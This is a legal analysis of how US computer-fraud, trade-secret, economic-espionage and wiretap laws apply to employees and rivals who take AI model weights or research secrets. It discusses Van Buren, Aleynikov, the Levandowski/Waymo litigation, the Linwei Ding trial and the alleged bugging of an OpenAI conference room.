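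Suppose another engineer, who works on the company's phone app, gets into a repository (a shared store of files) that the company has closed to everyone outside the training team. The repository is equivalent to Barrett's Folder X, so obtaining weights or training code from it exceeds authorized access even if the engineer never takes the files out of the building. The case is weaker if the company meant to close the repository but left it open to all staff by mistake. Even if a written policy allowed only the training team to enter, a defence lawyer would cite Ambro's opinion to argue that the gate was up.

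Using a colleague's login is harder to classify. In *Nosal II* (2016), Nosal's helpers had also left Korn/Ferry, and the firm had revoked their access. They used the login of Nosal's former assistant, who still worked there and let them. Judge Margaret McKeown of the Ninth Circuit held that they had acted without authorization, because only Korn/Ferry, not an employee with a password, could restore the permission it had withdrawn. Judge Stephen Reinhardt dissented because he feared the ruling would make ordinary password sharing a crime.

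*Nosal II* involved former employees, while Durenleau and Badaczewski still worked for NRA. A current engineer who borrows a colleague's password to reach closed weights falls between the two cases. Ambro's broad wording would help the engineer, but the facts before him were different. Badaczewski used Durenleau's account at Durenleau's request to retrieve her own document, and Ambro added that Durenleau had not intentionally exceeded her access because she believed her supervisors wanted the work done. An engineer who takes weights for a rival could hardly claim the same. The Justice Department also lists entering someone else's account as an example of conduct it may prosecute. The case for a violation would be much stronger if the engineer stole the password.

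Logging in after leaving the company is usually the clearest violation, if the company can prove who did it. Brekka's employer also accused him of using an old administrative login 14 months after he left. Both sides agreed that this would have been access without authorization. But the username and password were both "cbrekka", and he had left the email containing them on a work computer that other employees continued to use. The company lost on this claim because it could not show that he was the person who logged in.

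A rival that persuades an employee to send it the weights could be liable under the CFAA, even if the employee did not violate the law by copying them, if courts follow *Teva v. Sandhu*. In that 2018 case, the trial judge treated outsiders who induced an employee to share protected information as "akin to hackers". Ambro distinguished the decision, which came before *Van Buren*, and other courts may not follow it.

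### Access limits as legal boundaries

A developer's decisions about who can open which files therefore affect its legal position as well as its security. If a company lets all 2,000 of its employees read the weights, none of them violates the CFAA by copying the file. If it restricts access to the 20 who need it, the other 1,980 would generally have to bypass that restriction to copy the file, and doing so could be a federal crime. The restriction also helps show that the company took reasonable measures to protect a trade secret.

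Clear written rules still help prove that an employee knew an area was off limits, and they work best when they match the technical settings. Promptly revoking access also matters, because an employee who has resigned but still has a working account can argue that nobody withdrew permission.

The CFAA still does not cover the 20 people with access, who include those best placed to take a model. Nor does it cover an executive who can order staff to grant access. The company also has no CFAA claim against the researcher in the second test case, who took no files.

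### The $5,000 requirement

A company that wants to sue under the CFAA usually has to show at least $5,000 in "loss" within a year. The U.S. Code defines loss as the reasonable cost of responding to an offence, assessing the damage and restoring data or systems, plus lost revenue and other costs caused by an interruption of service. An outside investigator who charges $400 an hour would bill $5,000 in twelve and a half hours, so the amount itself is easy for an AI developer to reach.

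The definition of loss causes more trouble than the required amount. Copying a model does not interrupt service, so the sales a developer loses to a rival with the same weights don't count as loss, even if they run to hundreds of millions of dollars. Barrett noted in *Van Buren* that the definition focuses on technological harm, such as corrupted files. A defendant can therefore argue that even the cost of an investigation doesn't count if nothing was wrong with the computers and the company only wanted to know what the employee took.

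If the company's only qualifying harm is financial loss, it can recover only economic damages, though it can also ask for an injunction. It must sue within two years of the act or of discovering the damage, compared with three years from discovery under the Defend Trade Secrets Act.

### California Penal Code section 502

California's computer crime law is more useful against an employee with a valid login. Section 502 of the Penal Code applies to anyone who "knowingly accesses and without permission takes, copies, or makes use of" data from a computer. The permission requirement covers taking or using the data, so an engineer who is allowed to open the weights every day can still violate the law by copying them to a private account without permission.

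The Ninth Circuit drew this distinction in *United States v. Christensen* (2015), where a Los Angeles police officer had searched police databases for Anthony Pellicano, a Hollywood private investigator. The court threw out the officer's CFAA convictions because of *Nosal I*. But it held that California's section 502 covers someone who logs in with a valid password and then misuses the information. Van Buren might have been liable under that section if he had acted in California.

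Section 502 exempts employees acting within the scope of their job, meaning they do what is reasonably necessary for their work. A California appeals court relied partly on that exception in *Chrisman v. City of Los Angeles* (2007), when it held that another police officer had not broken section 502 by looking up friends and celebrities on a department computer. The decision is in tension with *Christensen*, and an employee accused of copying a model would certainly cite it. But it would be hard to argue that sending weights to a personal cloud account is part of anyone's job.

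A company suing under section 502 must show some damage or loss, but there is no $5,000 minimum. It can recover the cost of checking whether the access altered or damaged its data. The judge can also award legal fees, as well as punitive damages if the violation was wilful and involved malice, fraud or oppression. The company has three years to sue. The state can also prosecute, and the most relevant offences carry up to three years in prison.

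xAI chose this law when it sued Xuechen Li. Its complaint includes a claim under section 502 and none under the CFAA. The complaint does not explain the choice, but xAI had itself said that Li's job gave him access to components across the whole of its technology. It would have had great difficulty naming a gate that was closed to him, whereas under section 502 it could concentrate on the files it says he copied without permission.

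## Criminal theft of trade secrets and the Levandowski case

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) mostly doesn't apply to employees with a valid login, but they can still go to prison for stealing a trade secret. Under section 1832 of the Economic Espionage Act (EEA), guilt depends on whether the owner agreed to the copying and what the employee meant to do with the copy, not on whether the employee was allowed to open the file.

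### The elements of section 1832

Prosecutors have to prove five things beyond a reasonable doubt:

- the information was a trade secret;
- it concerned a product or service that someone uses, or plans to use, in trade between states or with other countries;
- the defendant knowingly took, copied, sent or received it without authorization;
- the defendant intended it to benefit someone other than the owner economically; and
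- the defendant intended to injure the owner, or knew that the theft would.

Criminal cases use the same definition of a trade secret as civil cases. Defendants sometimes argue that they didn't know the information met that definition, but courts have generally found it sufficient to prove that they knew it was confidential and belonged to someone else. An engineer who disguises a weights file before uploading it will have difficulty arguing that they didn't know this.

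The forbidden acts include stealing, concealing, photographing, downloading, uploading and communicating a secret, and buying or possessing one while knowing that somebody stole it. "Without authorization" here means without the owner's consent to the act itself, which differs from its meaning in the CFAA. The engineer's private copy of the weights is therefore unauthorized, even though the login was valid. A manager at the rival who accepts the file, knowing that the engineer stole it, commits the same crime.

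Section 1832's economic benefit requirement excludes some thefts that would greatly worry an AI developer. For example, an engineer might post a model's weights online because they believe powerful AI should belong to everyone. The Justice Department acknowledges in its manual for prosecutors that the section does not cover a thief who wants nobody to profit. Prosecutors could argue that the engineer expected companies to download the file and make money from it, but that expectation would be weaker evidence of intent than a desire for them to profit.

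People who took a model to gain political power could try a similar defence. It would probably fail, because a free copy of a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to build is an economic benefit, whatever they do with it.

The injury requirement is easier to meet, because prosecutors don't need to show a grudge or an actual loss. The defendant in *United States v. Hanjuan Jin* (2013) was a Motorola engineer whom customs officers had stopped at a Chicago airport with a one-way ticket to China and thousands of company documents. She argued that the phone technology in them was becoming obsolete. The Seventh Circuit upheld her conviction, and Judge Richard Posner wrote that the government did not have to prove that Motorola lost money. By the same reasoning, an employee who takes an older AI model could not avoid conviction just by showing that the developer has since trained a better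 one.

Intent is usually the element in dispute. Prosecutors rarely have a confession, so they rely on facts such as a job offer from a competitor, late-night copying, deleted logs or a false statement made when leaving the company. Without such facts, an employee who finds an old work backup in a drawer has broken a contract but has probably not committed a federal crime.

An individual faces up to 10 years in prison for each offence, and a fine that is normally capped at $250,000. For a company, the maximum fine is $5 million or three times the value of the stolen secret to that company, whichever is greater. That value includes the research costs the company avoided. A rival that saved $400 million by using stolen weights could in theory be fined $1.2 billion.

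### Attempt and conspiracy

Section 1832 punishes attempts and conspiracies as severely as completed thefts. An attempt requires a substantial step towards the theft, while a conspiracy requires an agreement and an act by one of the people involved. If the engineer and a manager at the rival agree that the engineer will bring the weights, and the engineer rents a server to hold them, both are guilty even if the company's security system blocks the upload.

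The leading case on these charges began with a sting. In 1997, Kai-Lo Hsu and Chester Ho went to a Philadelphia hotel to meet a man they believed was a dealer in technical information. They wanted to learn how Bristol-Myers Squibb, an American drug company, could make its cancer drug Taxol from plant cells. The man was an FBI agent, and he had brought a Bristol-Myers scientist who was helping the FBI. After the scientist showed them papers marked confidential, agents arrested Hsu and Ho.

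The defendants demanded complete copies of the papers, arguing that they could not be guilty of trying to steal a trade secret if the papers did not contain one. The trial judge ordered the government to hand the papers to the defence, and the government appealed.

In *United States v. Hsu* (1998), Judge Marjorie Rendell of the Third Circuit held that a defendant can be guilty of attempting or conspiring to steal a trade secret even if the information was not actually one, as long as the defendant believed it was. She pointed out that the opposite rule would make the government use real secrets in its stings and show them to the people it suspected of trying to steal them. The Sixth Circuit took the same view in *United States v. Yang* (2002).

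This helps AI developers in two ways. An FBI agent posing as a buyer can arrange to receive a file of meaningless numbers, so the real weights are never at risk. And the developer may not have to reveal a training recipe to the defendant's lawyers and experts at trial to prove that it was secret. In a prosecution for completed theft, the defence can contest whether the information was a trade secret, and it needs to see the information to do so.

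The drawback is that a person's guilt can depend on a mistaken belief. Suppose a researcher tells new colleagues about a training trick that she thinks only her old employer knows, but three universities have already published it. Under a literal reading of *Hsu*, she has committed attempted theft, even though nobody lost anything. A prosecutor would be unlikely to bring such a case, but the result is uncomfortable in a field where researchers change jobs often and many discover the same things.

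### *United States v. Aleynikov* and code that was not for sale

Sergey Aleynikov had plainly taken his employer's code, but he was freed because his case did not meet the requirement of a link to commerce. He wrote software that the bank Goldman Sachs used to trade shares within fractions of a second. Goldman paid him $400,000 a year. In 2009, a start-up called Teza offered him more than $1 million to help build its own trading system.

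On his last day at Goldman, Aleynikov encrypted more than 500,000 lines of source code and uploaded them to a server in Germany. He then deleted the encryption program and the record of his commands. He later downloaded the code at home and took a laptop and a flash drive to meetings at Teza in Chicago. The FBI arrested him when he flew back.

Judge Denise Cote dismissed the CFAA charge against Sergey Aleynikov before trial because Goldman Sachs had given him access to the code. The jury convicted him under section 1832 and the National Stolen Property Act, which forbids moving stolen goods across state lines. Cote sentenced him to 97 months in prison.

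The Second Circuit reversed both convictions in *United States v. Aleynikov* (2012). Chief Judge Dennis Jacobs held that code sent over the internet is not "goods" under the stolen property law, because Aleynikov had taken nothing physical. The same reasoning would apply to an engineer who uploads a weights file, so the law is of little use against such an engineer.

At the time, section 1832 covered only secrets related to a product "produced for or placed in" commerce. Goldman did not intend to sell or license its trading system, which was valuable because no other bank had it. Prosecutors argued that Goldman had produced the system for commerce because the system's whole purpose was to trade on national markets. Jacobs answered that, on this reading, the phrase would exclude almost nothing. He reasoned that Congress must have meant the phrase to limit section 1832, because it had left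 the phrase out of the neighbouring offence of economic espionage.

Jacobs's reading of the statute was reasonable, but it led to a strange result, since the secrets a company guards most closely are often the ones it would never sell. Judge Guido Calabresi agreed with the decision but doubted that lawmakers had meant to leave such conduct unpunished, and he hoped Congress would clarify the law.

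Congress amended the law that December, about ten months after the court had freed Aleynikov. The Theft of Trade Secrets Clarification Act replaced the old phrase with "a product or service used in or intended for use in" commerce. The new wording could not be applied to Aleynikov, because the Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws. New York State prosecuted him under its own law instead, and in 2018 its highest court upheld a conviction on one count. By then he had already served about a year in federal prison.

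### Why the amendment matters for an unreleased model

Goldman's trading system closely resembles an AI model that a developer never offers to customers but uses to write its own code, run experiments or help train the next model. Under the old wording of section 1832, a defence lawyer would have argued that the developer neither produced this model for commerce nor placed it there, and *Aleynikov* would have been a very strong precedent. If the court had agreed, the section would have protected a chatbot on sale to the public better than a more capable model that the developer kept for itself.

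Under the current wording, a model that writes code for products with customers in all fifty states seems to qualify.

The argument is weaker for a model used only for research, as it is in a civil suit under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, which has the same requirement. The defence could say that an internal experiment is not commerce. Prosecutors could usually point to methods the model shares with products on sale, but not if it had a new design that the company used nowhere else.

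### The files Anthony Levandowski took

Silicon Valley's best-known prosecution under section 1832 was that of Anthony Levandowski. He joined Google in 2007 and helped found its self-driving car project, Chauffeur, which Google later turned into a separate company, Waymo. He led the work on lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. Google paid him about $120 million in bonuses.

According to Waymo's court filings, Levandowski installed special software on his work laptop in December 2015 to reach the server that held the project's hardware designs. He downloaded more than 14,000 files, about 9.7 gigabytes. He then connected a memory card to the laptop for eight hours, and a few days later installed a new operating system, which erased most of the evidence.

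Levandowski resigned without notice on 27 January 2016. His new company, soon named Otto, worked on self-driving lorries. In August, Uber announced that it was buying Otto for a reported $680 million in shares, and put him in charge of its self-driving cars.

Waymo's suspicions became much stronger that December, when a supplier mistakenly copied a Waymo employee on an email with a drawing of an Otto circuit board attached. The board closely resembled Waymo's own. Google's logs had recorded the downloads a year earlier.

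### *Waymo v. Uber*

Waymo sued Uber and Otto in February 2017. It did not sue Levandowski, whose employment contracts required disputes to go to private arbitration. He was still the most important witness, and he invoked the Fifth Amendment.

In May 2017, Judge William Alsup of the federal court in San Francisco granted part of the injunction Waymo had requested. He found strong evidence that Levandowski had taken the files and that Uber knew or should have known it. He found much weaker evidence that the files had influenced Uber's designs. Alsup ordered Uber to keep Levandowski away from lidar work and to do what it could to get the files back. Uber fired him at the end of the month, after he refused to cooperate with its investigation.

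This was the only proceeding that limited what Levandowski could work on while the technology was still new, but the order came 17 months after the downloads. Lidar designs take a long time to turn into working cars, so an injunction could still protect a good part of their value then. By contrast, someone with stolen model weights and enough processors could have been running the model since the first day.

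Waymo first listed 121 trade secrets, but Alsup made it narrow the list for trial, which left eight. Shortly before the trial was due to start, federal prosecutors told Alsup about a letter written on behalf of a former Uber security employee. It alleged that a team at Uber had gathered competitors' secrets and used disappearing messages to avoid leaving evidence. Alsup was angry that Uber had not produced the letter, and he postponed the trial so Waymo could investigate.

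The trial began on 5 February 2018, and the companies settled on its fifth day. Waymo received 0.34 percent of Uber's shares, worth about $245 million at the agreed valuation of $72 billion. Uber also promised to keep Waymo's confidential information out of its hardware and software. Its chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, expressed regret but said he did not believe that any trade secrets had reached Uber.

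Because Waymo and Uber settled, no jury decided whether Uber had used any of Waymo's trade secrets. Under the settlement, an independent expert reviewed Uber's code. In 2019 Uber told its investors that the expert had found problems with some functions in its self-driving software, and that it might have to redesign them or pay for a licence. The civil suit gave Waymo a stake in Uber and a way to check its code, which the criminal case did not.

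### The arbitration and the bankruptcy

Google started arbitration against Levandowski in October 2016, before Waymo sued. It accused him of breaking his contracts and his duty of loyalty by preparing a competing business while he worked there and recruiting colleagues to join it. These claims did not require Google to prove that any of the 14,000 files was a trade secret.

The arbitrators ruled for Google, and a California court confirmed a $179 million award against Levandowski in March 2020. He filed for bankruptcy the same day. The award exceeded the total bonuses Google had paid him, and the arbitration was the only proceeding that took away what he had earned.

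When Uber bought Otto, it agreed to cover Levandowski against certain claims by his former employer. It later refused to pay, and the two sides fought over the agreement in bankruptcy court until 2022, when they reached a settlement with Google in which Uber would pay a substantial part of Levandowski's debt to Google. A competitor that badly wants an engineer can promise in advance to pay the engineer's damages, but the engineer must still serve any prison sentence.

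### The prosecution and the pardon

Alsup had referred the case to federal prosecutors on the day he issued the injunction, saying he took no position on whether they should bring charges. More than two years later, in August 2019, they charged Levandowski with 33 counts of theft and attempted theft of trade secrets. The files listed in the indictment included circuit diagrams, instructions for installing and testing lidar, and an internal document for tracking the project's progress.

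Prosecutors commonly charge a separate count for each secret or group of secrets. Linwei Ding, the Google engineer whose theft convictions a judge upheld in August 2026, at first faced only four counts, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*. In Levandowski's case, prosecutors also charged attempts, which gave them some protection because under *Hsu* they could still convict him of attempt over a file that turned out not to be a trade secret.

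Levandowski agreed in March 2020 to plead guilty to one count, and prosecutors dropped the other 32. The count concerned the tracking document, a weekly update on the project's goals, progress and unsolved technical problems. He admitted that the document was a trade secret, that he had downloaded it intending to benefit himself and Uber, and that he had opened it about a month after resigning. He also admitted downloading the 14,000 files. The plea agreement put the loss from the tracking document alone at up to $1.5 million.

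The conviction rested on a status report rather than a lidar design. Such a report can be very useful to a competitor and is small enough to email. The equivalent at an AI developer would be the training team's weekly notes on which experiments failed and what the team plans to try next.

On 4 August 2020, Alsup sentenced Levandowski to 18 months in prison, fined him $95,000 and ordered him to pay Waymo about $756,000 in restitution. Prosecutors had asked for 27 months in prison. The defence had asked for a year of home confinement, partly because Levandowski had recently had pneumonia and COVID was spreading in prisons. Alsup said home confinement would give "a green light to every future brilliant engineer to steal trade secrets". He called the theft the "biggest trade secret crime I have ever seen". He also ordered Levandowski to give talks on why he had gone to federal prison.

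Alsup's main reason was therefore the effect on other engineers, more than any danger from Levandowski, whom he praised as a brilliant engineer. This reasoning makes sense because fines and damages can look like a business cost to someone who expects to sell a company for hundreds of millions of dollars, especially if the buyer promises to pay them.

Unlike the other proceedings, the prosecution produced a public admission of theft from Levandowski, who had refused to testify in the civil case, and a prison sentence, which he never served. Alsup had let him stay free until the pandemic eased, and President Trump gave him a full pardon on 20 January 2021, Trump's last day in office. The White House named the investor Peter Thiel among the pardon's supporters and said that Levandowski had "paid a significant price for his actions". The pardon ended the federal punishment but not his debt to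 Google, because a president cannot forgive debts between private parties.

### The recorder at OpenAI

Levandowski left a record on a server, but in October 2026 federal prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer over an alleged plan to obtain the company's secrets without accessing any server.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) describes the accusation against Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi national who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025. On 30 September, staff found a recording device, wrapped in toilet paper, in a USB port behind a television in an executive conference room. The device's contents were encrypted, and OpenAI concluded that someone had installed it two days earlier. Security cameras had filmed Alfozan near the room on several dates, although he was not authorized to enter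 it or attend its meetings, which often covered unpublished research and product plans.

OpenAI staff allegedly found a second device in an unattended bag on 5 October (Constantin, 2026, *The charged OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket out of the US*). A camera still from the same day shows a man whom prosecutors identify as Alfozan looking behind the television. The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* reports investigators' claim that Alfozan used his wife's AI chatbot account to research how to build a continuous audio recorder and encrypt its memory card.

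FBI agents arrested Alfozan on 9 October, and OpenAI dismissed him the same day. The company says nobody took model weights, source code or customer data. These claims about Alfozan are allegations, and he pleaded not guilty on 6 November.

Alfozan faces one count of using, or trying to use, a device to intercept oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. The wording of the charge matches section 2511 of title 18, part of the federal Wiretap Act. Officials described the case in terms of national security, and the Justice Department's counterintelligence section helped with it. But prosecutors have not charged him with trade secret theft, economic espionage or computer fraud, and they have not alleged that a foreign government directed him.

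### Detention and release

The bail hearings have nevertheless focused mainly on whether a foreign government was involved. Alfozan had one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia for 12 October, three days after his arrest. His wife and baby son left the country the day after the arrest, on tickets that prosecutors say a Saudi military official booked and paid for. Prosecutors also say Alfozan was in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family.

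The defence offers innocent explanations for some of this. *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room planned to fly* (Ortutay and Marcelo, 2026) reports that, according to the defence, he bought the tickets more than two weeks before the alleged bugging because the family planned to spend his paternity leave in Saudi Arabia. He had lived in the United States for 15 years and had a citizenship interview the following month. His lawyers also say that the military official is his wife's brother-in-law, according to 凤凰网's Chinese-language report *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026).

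Magistrate Judge Alex Tse ordered him held without bail on 19 October, finding a "significant" risk that he would not appear in court, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles had offered to cover his whole bond. Tse compared the offer to a blank check. The comparison makes sense because a bond only discourages someone from fleeing if they or people close to them would lose the money.

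On 17 November, District Judge Vince Chhabria set the trial for 20 January 2027. *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he was worried the defence was not getting all the evidence it should.

A week later, Tse changed his mind about detention. Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026) quotes the defence as telling him that prosecutors admitted finding "no new evidence to support the theory that Mr. Alfozan was stealing trade secrets". Prosecutors replied that they were still investigating. Tse said there was "no spy story that we are talking about right now" and agreed to release Alfozan on a $1 million bond. According to Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026), Alfozan had to pay half himself, and three old friends guaranteed the rest. He must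 wear an ankle monitor and stay in Northern California.

The next day, prosecutors asked the court to revoke his release, arguing that his ties to Saudi Arabia still gave him a reason to flee. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* reported that a judge was due to hear the request on 3 December.

### Secrets that someone overhears

A person can steal a trade secret without taking a file. Section 1832 punishes anyone who obtains a secret by "fraud, artifice, or deception", which would seem to cover using a hidden microphone. In a civil suit, using one would count as espionage, which is one of the improper means of acquiring a secret.

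A completed theft would be hard to prove, because prosecutors would have to show that the recorder captured a particular trade secret, and no public document in the OpenAI case describes what it captured. An attempt charge would avoid that problem, because a person who bugs a room where executives discuss unpublished research presumably believes that he will hear secrets. But prosecutors would still need evidence that he intended someone to benefit economically. The alleged chatbot searches are good evidence of a plan to record, but they give little indication of who would have received the recordings.

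The Wiretap Act requires none of this. It protects private conversations on any subject, and prosecutors don't have to prove a motive. It also covers a person who "endeavors" to use a device, so the charge does not depend on decrypting the memory card. The charge is easier to prove than trade secret theft, but its maximum sentence is half as long.

The Act would be less useful against someone who was invited to take part in the conversation. Federal law generally lets a participant record a conversation secretly, unless the purpose is to commit a crime or a civil wrong. California requires everyone's consent to record a confidential conversation, but neither law forbids an invited researcher to listen and remember. If the researcher later repeats a training method to a competitor, prosecutors would have to rely on section 1832 and prove what two people said to each other without a recording.

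## Economic espionage and the case of the Google engineer Linwei Ding

The OpenAI engineer Abdulrahman Alfozan is not charged with economic espionage, which requires a link to a foreign government. That link is hard to prove. In January 2026 a jury found such a link in the case of the Google engineer Linwei Ding, but seven months later the judge ruled that the evidence could not support the verdict.

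### What section 1831 adds to ordinary theft

Section 1831 of the Economic Espionage Act (EEA) covers the same acts as section 1832, the ordinary theft offence, from copying a secret to possessing one that somebody else stole. It also covers attempts and conspiracies. Unlike section 1832, it requires that the defendant intend or know that the offence will benefit a foreign government, instrumentality or agent.

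A foreign agent is an officer, employee or other representative of a foreign government. A foreign instrumentality is a body that a foreign government "substantially" owns, controls, sponsors, commands, manages or dominates, such as a state university or a state-owned chipmaker. The senators who managed the bill in 1996 said that "substantially" meant material or significant, not technical or tenuous. An AI start-up would probably not be an instrumentality if a government fund owned 2 percent of it, unless the government also directed its work.

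If prosecutors can prove the foreign link, they don't have to show that the defendant wanted anyone to benefit economically or meant to injure the owner. The secret also doesn't have to relate to a product or service in commerce, so section 1831 clearly covers a model that the developer uses only for research. The maximum fine for an individual rises from $250,000 to $5 million per offence.

### What counts as a benefit

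The House committee that worked on the bill wanted courts to read "benefit" broadly, to include strategic, tactical and reputational benefits as well as economic ones. A foreign intelligence agency that used stolen weights to find flaws in American software would gain a strategic benefit even if nobody made money from it.

In 2025 Ding asked Judge Vince Chhabria of the federal court in San Francisco to dismiss the espionage charges before trial, arguing that no foreign government had sponsored or coordinated the theft. Chhabria refused, writing that "the text requires no such government interaction", even though the section's title contains the word "espionage", Courthouse News reported. He also held that the defendant doesn't have to disclose the secret to a foreign government. An employee who copies a file for a foreign ministry has therefore committed the offence even if the FBI arrests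 them before they hand it over.

Chhabria thought the prosecutors had enough evidence to go to trial. According to PYMNTS, the evidence included an internal company memo about partnering with Chinese public universities and local governments, which could count as foreign government bodies. But he already doubted the larger accusation that Ding was trying to benefit China rather than himself. Law360's *USA v. Ding* (2024), a running record of the case, quotes him as calling that claim "dubious".

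Because "benefit" has a broad meaning, section 1831 may also cover an engineer who posts a model's weights online without wanting anyone to profit, a case that section 1832 fits badly. Prosecutors could argue that anyone who publishes one of the most advanced models knows that some foreign government will download and use it. Chhabria's 2025 ruling would help them, because it removes the objection that no foreign government was involved in the theft, but a court might still think the argument stretches the offence too far.

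### What Ding took, and when

Google hired Ding in 2019 as a software engineer to help develop its supercomputing data centres. He uploaded company documents to a personal cloud account from May 2022 to April 2023. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case* reports a total of 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages. The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* reports more than 2,000 pages, presumably counting only those that prosecutors said contained trade secrets.

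Around June 2022, a month after the uploads began, Ding was discussing a job as chief technology officer of a young Chinese technology company. By early 2023 he was setting up his own company in China, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, and acting as its chief executive. He kept his job at Google throughout. Prosecutors alleged that while Ding was in China, another employee scanned his badge at a Google building to make it appear that he was at work.

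Zhisuan planned to build a system that would make thousands of AI chips work together as one supercomputer. Ding pitched it to investors in Beijing in November 2023, according to The Wire China. He had joined a start-up programme run by MiraclePlus, a Beijing venture capital firm, which gave Zhisuan seed money in return for a share of the company, according to IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026).

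Most of the evidence about the Chinese government comes from autumn 2023. Ding showed investors slides that cited national policies promoting AI. In late 2023 he applied to a "talent plan" in Shanghai, one of the government programmes that encourage skilled people to bring their work to China. He wrote in his application that he would help bring China's computing infrastructure up to "the international level". In December 2023, less than two weeks before resigning from Google, he downloaded the documents from the cloud account to his own computer.

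Ding took documents about infrastructure, not model weights. The documents described Google's Tensor Processing Units (the chips it designs for AI), its systems built on graphics processors, its network cards, and the software that coordinates thousands of chips. According to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026), some of the chip designs were meant to give Google an advantage over Amazon and Microsoft and make it less dependent on Nvidia. Nobody could have used the documents to run Gemini, Google's model, and Zhisuan would still have needed chips and a data centre. A foreign government could use stolen weights much sooner than it could use documents like these.

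### The charges and the verdict

In March 2024, a grand jury charged Ding only with trade secret theft. A superseding indictment replaced the first in February 2025. It divided the documents into seven categories of trade secrets and charged one count of theft and one of economic espionage for each, 14 counts in all. The espionage charges carried longer maximum sentences and shifted the focus of the case from a disloyal employee to China.

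At the trial in January 2026, prosecutor Molly Priedeman told the jury that the documents would let Ding "skip huge parts of the design process" for an AI supercomputer. Google had spent more than ten years on that work, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026). Ding's lawyer, Grant Fondo, answered that his client had never used the files, transferred them or tried to sell them, and that prosecutors were therefore asking the jury to guess what Ding would have done.

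Fondo also argued that Google had not taken reasonable measures to protect the documents. *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (Poritz, 2026) reported that more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of them. This was probably his best point on the theft charges, since a secret open to that many people is not closely guarded. The jury still found Ding guilty on all 14 counts on 29 January, after about three hours of deliberation.

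An FBI official called Ding's conviction the first for AI-related economic espionage, and news reports repeated the description. Chhabria has since overturned the economic espionage part of the verdict, so the description is no longer accurate.

### Why the judge acquitted Ding of espionage

Ding asked for an acquittal or a new trial on every count. He also claimed that prosecutors had improperly excluded jurors of Chinese descent, but Chhabria rejected that claim in June, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. On 29 June Chhabria upheld the theft convictions. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026) quotes him as finding "overwhelming evidence" that Ding uploaded the secrets to benefit himself and Zhisuan. Chhabria left the seven espionage counts for a later decision, and on 20 August he entered a judgment of acquittal on all of them.

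His reasoning, as he developed it at the hearings and in the August order, runs roughly as follows:

- A defendant must intend or know that a foreign government will benefit at the time of the theft, not just later.
- The theft that prosecutors presented to the jury was the uploading, which ended in April 2023.
- The evidence of Ding's interest in the Chinese government dated from September to December 2023.
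- The download in December came at the right time, but prosecutors had not presented it to the jury as a theft.
- Even in late 2023, the evidence showed that Ding wanted to make money from the Chinese government, not that he wanted to benefit it.

At a hearing in June, Chhabria said it was "very hard" to conclude that Ding "had that intent in April" from what he did in September or October. Chhabria thought Ding had already completed the theft by then and asked how the December download could be the same crime.

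In the August order, Chhabria then considered what the later evidence proved. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes his finding that nothing at trial indicated that Ding's colleagues in China had ties to the government, or that Ding meant to give it any trade secrets. By late 2023, Ding had merely developed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government". Law360 reports that Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

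### The prosecution's answer on timing

Prosecutor Casey Boome argued that a reasonable jury could find that Ding had planned to work with Chinese state bodies as early as May 2022, because he eventually carried out that plan. People do often act on old plans, but Ding was discussing a job at a different company a month after the uploads began, which makes it hard to believe he already had a government strategy for Zhisuan.

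Priedeman made a better argument when she told Chhabria that the uploads and the December download were "different means of committing the same crime", with the same secrets and the same goal. Section 1831 gives this some support because it forbids possessing a stolen trade secret as well as taking one, and the caption of the Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment* cites the part that covers possession. If Ding had the necessary intent in November 2023, he could have committed the offence that month by keeping the documents, whatever he had intended when he uploaded them.

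In an earlier espionage case, Dongfan Chung, an engineer at Boeing, kept hundreds of thousands of pages of company documents at home, and prosecutors charged him with possessing some of them for China's benefit. The Ninth Circuit upheld his convictions in *United States v. Chung* (2011). Its opinion describes letters he had exchanged with people in China since 1979, including one in which he said he wanted to contribute to the country's modernisation. The letters were far too old to be the basis of a charge, but they helped prove why he still had the documents decades later.

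Prosecutors could have made the same sort of argument to Ding's jury, and Chhabria complained that they hadn't. Fondo told him that prosecutors could have cured the problem "with a few sentences" at trial but could not change their case after the verdict. This seems fair to Ding, since a jury can only convict someone of the crime that prosecutors ask it to consider. In a future case, prosecutors can easily avoid the timing problem by telling the jury that each upload, each download and the continued possession of the files is an offence, and by matching each of them to the evidence of intent from the same period.

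Defence lawyers Adams and Brown write in *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage* (2026) that timing, and even a defendant's ineptitude, can undermine proof of an intent to benefit a foreign government. Someone who steals carelessly and has only vague plans leaves less evidence of a foreign purpose than a spy who is following instructions.

### Profiting from a government and benefiting it

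Better presentation would not overcome Chhabria's distinction between making money from a government and benefiting it, but that distinction is more open to challenge than the rest of his reasoning. A company that sells a government a working AI supercomputer benefits that government in any ordinary sense, whatever the company's motive. Section 1831 also covers a defendant who knows that a government will benefit without intending it. An engineer who takes model weights to sell to a foreign army should not escape the charge just because his only motive was money.

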